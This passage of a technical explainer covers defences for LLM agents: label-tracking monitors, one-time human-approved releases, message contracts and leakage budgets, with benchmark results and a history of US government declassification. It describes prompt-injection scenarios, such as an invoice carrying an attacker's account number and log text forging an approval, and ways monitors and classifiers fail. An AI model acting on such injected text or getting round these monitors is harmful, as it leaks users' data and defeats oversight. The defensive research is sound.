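
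### Labels that last from one request to the next

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) designed a system that stores labels this way. For example, a user might ask an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, then on Tuesday tell it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent could pay the attacker, even if the conversation has been cleared in between.

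In SPA, a language model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan uses six kinds of step, such as calling a tool, retrieving a stored result or branching on a condition. A checker then follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step would break the policy. If a condition depends on a secret, the steps it controls also take the secret's label. An ordinary program carries out an accepted plan exactly as written. SPA doesn't return a rejected plan for revision, so the agent can't keep adjusting a plan until it passes.

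After the run, SPA stores each result's value, its label, and a description of what it represents. The model that plans the next request receives only the description. If the plan uses the result, a retrieval step fetches the value and restores its old label. Summaries also keep the labels of their source text. Stored data can therefore remain available without violating the condition for a sound window.

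To test reuse, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. They ran both versions of the benchmark with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano.

| Benchmark | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with them | Attacks successful without label checks | Attacks successful with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
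| successive requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Planning in advance already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the label checks added little measurable protection here, and they almost halved the number of completed tasks. On the original benchmark, the checks stopped about 53% of runs, typically because a plan used untrusted data for an action that required trusted data. The figures therefore don't measure how often secrecy labels would block work.

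When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, SPA with label checks retrieved it 89.9% of the time. But the attacks were a weak test of delayed harm, because they mostly targeted a tool's immediate output. Even when Girrens and Wang let later planners read the stored values directly, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. AgentDojo also has no real timestamps, so it can't test a time window of hours or days.

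False labels also persist. If the agent saves notes from the mislabeled handbook in March, the notes are still labeled Sensitive in June. As in Tether, correcting the handbook's label wouldn't clear the notes, because SPA records which request produced a stored result but not which files went into it.

### One message to one recipient

A designer can also leave the label alone and permit a single message. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls) that can do this. The organization keeps a register of destinations and sets how sensitive the data sent to each may be. The agent can't declare a destination trusted. If a message is more sensitive than its destination may normally receive, the runtime can ask a person to approve a one-time release, provided the register allows exceptions for data that sensitive.

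The release specifies the agent process, the operation, the recipient and the exact payload, which the runtime identifies by a digital fingerprint. It also records the versions and labels of all the sources, the task's current limits on the agent, and a deadline. The agent can't pass the release to another agent. Just before sending, the runtime checks these details again, and any change makes the release invalid. The release can be used for only one send, and the sources keep their labels.

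If the connection fails, the runtime makes the release available again only if it can confirm that sending never began. If the message might have gone out, the runtime treats the release as used and doesn't retry automatically, because one approval could otherwise produce two emails.

In Agent libOS, lowering the label on a file or other stored object requires a separate administrator's right over that object, and the agent's standard memory tools can't request the change. This keeps declassification separate from correction. A secrecy release also can't make untrusted data count as trusted.

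An optional classifier can examine approval requests and either send them to a person or stop the runtime from approving them automatically. It can't approve requests itself because its output has no "allow" field. The runtime can automatically approve only a fixed list of low-risk operations, such as reading files, and only if all the other rules permit them. Text that fools the classifier therefore can't by itself get a message released, but the classifier also can't clear a false label.

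In Zhang's test of 33 scripted tasks covering 119 attempted actions, the runtime allowed no unauthorized action and blocked no authorized one. A simplified version that only asked for confirmation allowed 20 unauthorized actions out of 64. Zhang built that version to show what the missing parts contribute, so the result doesn't measure how well commercial products work.

In 12 further runs with a real language model, the agent completed all the tasks safely. Zhang used only one model configuration, and 12 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. None of these tests measured whether people approve the right releases.

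### The water report, from request to deadline

Suppose the utility has registered the newspaper as a destination that may receive Sensitive data with a release. The handbook still has its false label, and the agent is ready to send the report.

| Time | Event | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | agent tries to email `report.pdf` to the newspaper | blocks and requests a release |
| 10:20 | reviewer reads the email, the report and the handbook, and approves | issues one release, valid until 17:00 |
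| 10:25 | agent fixes a typing error and tries to send the new version | blocks: the payload has changed |
| 10:30 | agent sends the approved version | allows it and uses up the release |
| 10:35 | agent tries to send the same report to a radio station | blocks: the recipient is different and the release is used up |
| 17:00 | deadline passes | would reject the release even if the agent hadn't used it |

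If a colleague had edited the handbook at 10:22, the monitor would also have blocked the 10:30 email, because the release applied only to the earlier version.

The handbook remains Sensitive throughout, so next quarter's report will need another release unless someone with the right to change the label corrects it.

### Limits on later use

A one-time release controls whether a message is sent but not what the recipient does with it. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents that work together inside one system. Each message carries a contract that specifies its purpose, its recipient, the fields it may contain, how long it is valid, and whether the recipient may forward, log or store it.

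In one example, an agent knows why a person is unavailable, perhaps for a medical reason, while a coordinating agent needs only a meeting time. The application offers several possible replies, from the full explanation to a single free slot. A validator discards replies that break the contract or don't give the coordinator enough information. The system then sends the remaining reply with the lowest estimated risk. For this meeting, the contract permits only the selected slot and whether it is feasible, expires after one turn, and forbids forwarding and storage.

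A monitor checks the contract again whenever an agent forwards, stores or retrieves the message. Anything derived from the message can have tighter limits but not looser ones, so a summary can't expire later than the original or go to more recipients. A copy may still exist after the deadline, but its restrictions still apply.

Xu and colleagues tested the contracts by releasing the same text under different controls and then attempting forbidden uses, such as forwarding it or retrieving it after expiry.

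| Control on the released text | Forbidden uses that succeeded | Permitted deliveries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| safe wording only | 99.9% | 100% |
| general monitor | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| MNC contract | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The 99.9% figure follows almost directly from the design, because careful wording can't stop anyone from forwarding a message. The general monitor did nearly as well as the contracts, so most of the benefit came from having a program check later uses at all.

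These limits apply only where the monitor can observe the data. They could stop the utility's own agents from storing a message, but they can't control what the newspaper does with the report once it has it. Agent libOS has the same limitation. For outside recipients, a deadline can only limit when the agent may send something.

### Many small releases

Under these contracts too, repeated releases can together reveal more than any single release does. If a coordinator asks every week whether someone is free on Tuesday at 10:00, ten "no" answers suggest a regular appointment, even though each answer was within its scope.

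One version of MNC keeps a running total. It estimates how well an attacker could guess the private fact from everything released so far, and charges each new message for the increase:

charge = max(0, risk after the message − risk before it)

The charges may not exceed a budget B. Xu and colleagues varied B in 600 runs per setting on MAGPIE, a benchmark in which several agents coordinate while keeping some facts private. The "attacker's gain" below is how much more often the best of five simulated attackers guessed the private fact when it saw the agents' internal messages as well as the final result.

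| Budget B | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain | Runs in which the system declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

Raising the budget from 1.0 to 2.0 increased leakage but did not help the agents complete more tasks. With unrestricted messages, the attacker's gain was 32.6 points and the agents completed only 37.3% of tasks, so short, well-chosen messages also helped the agents coordinate.

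If the risk estimator misses a pattern, messages that reveal it use up almost none of the budget. The total used also has to carry over between runs and cover everyone who might share what they learn. Otherwise, an agent could start again with a full budget or spread its answers over several recipients. The tests used three older models with seven or eight billion parameters, and other attackers might infer more than the five that Xu and colleagues tried.

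Some tasks also need more private information than a short answer can hold. On 400 cases that included such tasks, MNC without a budget exposed forbidden information in 4.2% of cases and completed 68.4% of tasks, compared with 58.4% and 86.5% for unrestricted messages. A version with both a budget and a trusted program that did the private part of the work exposed information in 1.6% of cases and completed 80.4% of tasks. This moved some of the risk to the trusted program, which has to see the private data.

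### Values with a fixed form

A system can limit content more strictly by letting only certain kinds of value through. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this to untrusted data. Suppose a coding agent reads an error log that an outsider could have altered. The agent needs the name of the failed file from the log to fix the problem, but nothing in the log should be able to approve a change or choose a different tool.

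The model proposes a file path from the log. Trusted code converts the path to a standard form, checks it against the repository and the policy, and issues it as a value that can fill only the file-path field of a particular action. If the log also contains the word "approved", the agent can't put that word in the approval field. The agent can quote the log in a comment, but the quoted text counts as untrusted again if another agent reads it later.

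Some content doesn't fit into a small field. A software patch, for example, may depend throughout on an outsider's bug report. Trusted code then works out how the patch would change the repository and authorizes only that change to that version of the repository. A final check ties the fields, the change and a single-use permission to one action. If any of them differs from what was approved, the action doesn't run.

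Santos-Grueiro calls these steps declassification, but they are closer to endorsement because they let untrusted data influence an action. The same technique could limit the release of secrets. For the water report, a trusted program could read the handbook and give the agent only a code for one of 16 page layouts. The agent's context would stay Public because the agent never reads the handbook. Even if the file were really a salary list, each code could leak at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, though ten codes could leak 40. Someone would still have to authorize this release, and Santos-Grueiro didn't test whether the method protects secrets.

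In 400 test runs on software repositories, the system completed 231 tasks safely and allowed no unauthorized field, change or call. Of the rest, 73 failed because the program couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the system authorized no change, and 35 because the authorized change didn't solve the task. The absence of unauthorized actions shows that the check enforced its policy, but the policy itself could still be wrong. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that the validators catch every harmful value.

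### How wide to make a scope

A release can work as designed and still leak data if its scope is too wide. For example, the recipient might be a mailing list that anyone can join. Checking the release again before sending won't catch this, because the message matches what the reviewer approved.

Santos-Grueiro's review of the policies for 24 kinds of action initially found 18 problems, nine of them serious. They included releases with no specified destination, free text accepted as approval, and fields for inert text that could hold too much. Santos-Grueiro fixed the policies before the final audit, but warned that policies written by others would still need review. An organization can test its own scopes by listing the recipients and files each one covers, and by trying some that it should exclude.

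Naming the exact message and recipient prevents most of these mistakes but requires more approvals. If the water utility sends its report to four newspapers every quarter, it needs 16 releases a year, plus another whenever a draft changes after approval, all because of one false label on the handbook. To avoid these repeats, the monitor could count how often each source leads to an approved release and, after the second or third, have someone who knows the file check its label.

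## Observed practice: document declassification by reviewers, dates and software

The United States government has removed sensitivity labels from documents for decades, using human reviewers, fixed dates and, more recently, a machine-learning model. Most of these labels were correct when officials applied them, so removing them is usually declassification rather than correction. The record is still useful for judging how to clear false labels, because officials rechecked some of the opened documents and counted those that should have stayed closed.

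### Release after 25 years

From World War II on, the White House and federal agencies produced many billions of classified pages. Most stayed classified indefinitely until President Clinton signed an order in 1995, according to *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (2013). Its successor, Executive Order 13526 of 2009, automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value once they are 25 years old. The official who classifies something can also set an earlier date (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under the order's *Sec. 3.3 Automatic Declassification*, records that form one block of files are not automatically declassified until the newest of them is old enough. A time window in a monitor works the same way if it counts from the latest sensitive read.

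According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, an agency head can exempt specific information only if its release would be expected to damage national security and one of nine grounds applies. Agencies can also ask to exempt a whole series of files. An interagency panel can refuse, and the agency head can then appeal to the President.

The 1995 order did not require anyone to read a record before its declassification date. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006), nobody expected the process to be error-free. (The office, part of the National Archives, oversees the classification system.) The government accepted that some sensitive records would be released, and relied on their age to limit the harm and on exemptions to hold back the most sensitive files.

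Agencies review many pages before the deadline. They declassified over a billion pages between October 1995 and September 2004, and still had 155 million pages of text to review by the end of 2006, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report to the President on Declassification*. In fiscal year 2016 they reviewed 102,172,703 pages and declassified 43,943,600 (43%), according to Information Security Oversight Office figures relayed in infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). In fiscal year 2024 the work took the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees, 390 of them on automatic declassification, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

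An "automatic" declassification date still depends on people. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes two sets of records from the commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks: a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reports to the President and a collection of seventeen interviews. The commission wanted its records opened, but both sets were still classified as their 25-year deadlines approached. The board, which advises the President and Congress, was still pressing for their release.

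The rule makes sense mainly because most secrets become less sensitive over time. A negotiating position from 25 years ago seldom matters to the next negotiation. A salary list doesn't become less sensitive between step 4 and step 24 of an agent's run, so a time window in a monitor is sound only if every remnant of the data is gone or still labeled.

### Nuclear information in opened records

Some information remains sensitive even after decades. US law treats nuclear weapons information separately from other classified information and exempts it from the 25-year rule. *Restricted Data* covers subjects such as weapon design, and *Formerly Restricted Data* covers subjects such as stockpiles and storage sites. When Congress became concerned that reviewers were releasing such information by mistake, it required the Department of Energy to report these releases. The department began rereading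 opened records at the National Archives in 1999, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*.

The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) and six earlier reports in the series give these counts. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Department of Energy report | Pages examined | Documents found | Pages with nuclear information | Such pages per million |
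|---|---|---|---|---|
| third | about 100 million | 288 | 840 | 8 |
| fourth | about 28 million | 20 | 60 | 2 |
| twelfth | about 1.28 million | 489 | 574 | 448 |
| nineteenth | 150,960 | 59 | 115 | 762 |
| twenty-first | 2,591,400 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| twenty-second | 465,760 | 116 | 736 | 1,580 |
| twenty-fifth | 4,031,160 | 515 | 1,193 | 296 |

The highest rate is more than 700 times the lowest, so an average would mean little. The batches came from different collections, and reviewers may have examined some more closely than others. The official totals are also inconsistent. The Information Security Oversight Office gave a total of over 35 million pages for the whole effort by 2006, but the third report alone lists about 100 million.

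Mistakes this rare are hard to find by random sampling. At the rate in the twenty-fifth report, an auditor would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen pages to have a 95% chance of finding one with nuclear information. At the rate in the twenty-first, it would take about 860,000 pages. An organization that audits its agents' past releases should therefore add targeted checks, starting with the offices that handle the most sensitive data.

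Wrong markings may explain many of the releases. Of the 515 documents in the twenty-fifth report, 307 had an improper marking for level, category or downgrading. An exemption for a whole category works only if someone has recorded which documents belong to it, and here the label was often missing or wrong. The Department of Energy found no such error in the other 208 documents, so reviewers must have missed the information in those for some other reason.

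Age didn't make this material safe. Much of the design information dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and the department warned that older designs could be the most useful to a country seeking its first weapon, because they are less sophisticated. Likewise, a monitor should not apply time limits to kinds of data that stay dangerous indefinitely, such as medical records or passwords that nobody has changed.

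The Department of Energy withdrew all 515 documents from public access and trained other agencies' reviewers, and it credited the training with reducing the rate of new mistakes. It had also started checking records before release. The Secretary of Energy wrote to Senator John Warner that the department had raised the number of its auditors at the National Archives from 15 to 44, and that they had stopped the release of about 2,250 improperly declassified documents.

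Checking before release matters even more for an agent. The archives could take a box off the open shelves, perhaps before many people had looked in it, but the water utility can't take back an email sent to a newspaper. A later audit of the agent's messages could still find the labeler's mistake and prevent the next leak.

### When reviewers check other reviewers

Other agencies reread opened records too, and their mistakes mostly ran in the opposite direction. The Information Security Oversight Office identified ten such efforts, which together removed at least 25,315 records from public access. It then judged a sample of 1,353 of them for itself:

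| Oversight office's judgment | Share of sampled withdrawals |
|---|---|
| clearly met the standard for staying classified | 64% |
| questionable | 12% |
| clearly did not meet the standard | 24% |

The share of sound withdrawals ranged from 50% to 98% across the different efforts. These figures measure disagreement only about records that an agency had already decided to withdraw, so they don't show how often two reviewers would disagree about an ordinary file, where most decisions are presumably easier. The sample also left out the nuclear information.

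One case involved 55 boxes of records from the State Department's intelligence bureau. Because a reviewer and the archives misunderstood each other, staff had released some records that the State Department and the CIA meant to withhold, and withheld some that the agencies meant to release. The CIA then reviewed the boxes several times, widening its search each time. It first proposed to release 32% of the first group of records it selected in full and to classify less than 1% in full. It eventually withheld that whole group and about as many others, for a total of 3,147 records. Many of these were unclassified, and the CIA removed them to hide which of the others mattered.

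The CIA also classified some records, often fifty years after they were written as unclassified, solely because a CIA official's name was on the distribution list. The secretary's handbook was falsely labeled in a similar way, because of one word in its file name. A re-audit of an agent's releases needs an independent check, or it will replace missed leaks with new false labels. The oversight office warned that withdrawing a record sometimes draws attention to it, so a re-audit can also make a leak worse.

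Rereading also created a backlog. While the Department of Energy was looking for nuclear information, it flagged other records that might contain other secrets. By 2006, an estimated 2,164 of these records were waiting for the National Archives to review them or send them to the right agency, and the public couldn't see them in the meantime.

Agencies may also apply different standards to the same document. It is not unusual for the State Department to approve a release and the CIA to overrule it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026. The National Archives can't resolve the disagreement because it has no authority to declassify other agencies' records. The institute campaigns for more openness, but its explanation fits the oversight office's finding that reviewers sometimes failed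 to recognize another agency's information. A monitor can avoid some of these problems by recording an owner for each sensitive source, so that a question about the salary list goes straight to the payroll office.

According to the same article, the government stopped publishing counts of classification decisions after the 2017 count because the agencies' data were too poor. Without such a count, nobody can calculate what share of the government's labels are false.

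### The State Department's cable model

The State Department has used software to review cables, the reports that its embassies and consulates send home. It trained a machine-learning model on reviewers' decisions from 2020 and 2021 about confidential and secret cables from 1995 and 1996, then tried the model on over 78,000 cables from 1997. An official told Government Executive (2023) that the model agreed with human reviewers around 96% of the time. An official quoted in FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* put the figure for the same cables at 97% to 99%. The same official said at an event covered by Federal News Network that some of the disagreements came from problems in the data rather than questions of secrecy.

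*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the department next used the model on the 1998 cables, which nobody had reviewed yet. The model gave each cable a score from 0 to 1, with low scores for cables that resembled those reviewers had declassified. It declassified cables that scored below 0.10, exempted those above 0.90, and left the rest to people. At first, 39% of the cables fell between those thresholds. Reviewers checked a sample of the model's decisions, the team retrained it on the results, and the share fell to 8%. The reviewers then checked a second sample.

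| Model's decision | First check: cables | First check: reviewers agreed | Second check: cables | Second check: reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| declassify | 1,587 | 99.9% | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| exempt | 1,427 | 86.9% | 405 | 58.1% |

People read every cable the model classified with low confidence, every cable it marked for exemption, and a random sample of those it marked for declassification. They decided 20% of the cases. Release was therefore the only decision the model could make without human review. This saves the most work when nearly everything is harmless, but wrong releases get the least human review.

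Stehle and colleagues put the accuracy of the process at 99%, plus or minus one point. State declassified 98% of the 1998 cables and exempted 2%, so a program that released everything would have matched the final result 98% of the time, which is within that margin. The checks on released cables are better evidence. Reviewers objected to between 0.1% and 0.5% of the model's releases, well below the 2% expected if the model had chosen cables at random.

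Suppose people review 20,000 of 100,000 cables and exempt 2,000 of them from declassification, while the model releases the other 80,000. If 0.5% of the model's releases are wrong, 400 sensitive cables get out, which is one in six of all the sensitive ones. If 0.1% are wrong, 80 get out, or one in 26. By the earlier formula for when to clear a label, a 0.5% error rate is acceptable as long as a wrong release does less than 199 times the harm of needlessly withholding a cable. That may well be true of diplomatic reports from 1998, but it would not be true of payroll data.

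These estimates treat the reviewers' decisions as correct, but some were wrong. Agreement on exemptions fell to 58.1% in the second check because reviewers had misread the guidance, and State resolved this by going over the policy with them. Without the model, the reviewers might have released cables that the policy protected. When a second labeler and a human reviewer disagree, the monitor shouldn't default to the reviewer's label, and someone should find out why they disagree.

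The 98% figure also covers only the State Department's own interests. A cable may contain another agency's information, and in mid-2024 the department was still improving a separate model that identifies cables to refer to other agencies.

Cables were a favorable case for software. They have a uniform structure, which the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) gives as one reason for starting with them. The people who wrote them in the 1990s also did not know that a model would read them. An agent's files and emails vary much more, and a stranger may have written some of them to influence a labeler. The State Department's results are therefore weak evidence of how a similar model would perform under attack. Even with cables, the department keeps people involved partly to notice when the topics change, because a model trained on cables from 1995 may not recognize what was sensitive in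 2001.

By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, and the department said it had cut the volume for human review by 80%. In December 2024 the department's historians talked about using AI to speed up declassification more widely and hoped for results in 2025, according to the Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation* (2024). The model's later status is unclear, and the department doesn't seem to have published performance figures for 2025 or 2026. The Public Interest Declassification Board saw demonstrations of the CIA's declassification tools in July 2025 and heard about a research laboratory's tests on real data, but its annual report gives no error rates for either.

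### Downgrading from a mixed-level system

Security engineers long insisted that, on computers holding data at several classification levels, a reliable person approve anything that moved to a lower level. Many such computers ran in *system high* mode, in which every user had clearance for the most secret data on the machine and the machine did not separate the levels. Every file was therefore treated as belonging to the highest level, even if it contained nothing secret.

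Letting a program release files marked Unclassified would have been convenient but unsafe, because the marking came from the same machine that had mixed the data. A faulty or malicious program could have put the wrong marking on a secret file or hidden secret data inside a harmless one. The file's format, name and apparent contents were just as unreliable, so an automatic check had nothing trustworthy to use. A human reader at least brought knowledge from outside the machine. Engineers knew that people make mistakes and can't see everything hidden in a file, and some organizations installed automatic filters anyway and accepted the risk.

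An agent's context resembles one of these machines because it holds public and sensitive text together, and the model can combine them freely. Anything the agent writes is therefore open to the same doubt as a system-high file. This makes relabeling a source easier to justify than relabeling what the agent wrote after reading it. A second model can judge the handbook from a clean copy, but for `report.pdf` it must judge text that a possibly misled agent produced.

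### Asking for a reason

Microsoft Purview, which manages sensitivity labels on documents and emails, uses a lighter form of human review. It can ask users to justify lowering or removing a label. The standard answers include that the earlier label was incorrect and that it no longer applies, so the log can separate corrections from other changes. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published figures on whether the question prevents wrong changes. Many users probably choose whichever answer is quickest, since people readily approve an agent's actions once they tire of being asked.

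Even a carelessly written reason can help an auditor later, because it shows who changed the label and what they claimed. The Information Security Oversight Office found that agencies' poor records of their declassification decisions contributed to the problems it uncovered. After its audit, the agencies agreed to disclose how many records they withdrew, and the *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* lists withdrawals by responsible agency.

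A monitor can log the same details for every cleared label, along with the version of the file. But the reviewer has to supply the reason for clearing the label. Having to explain a change may make a person hesitate, while an agent can easily produce a plausible explanation for any change.
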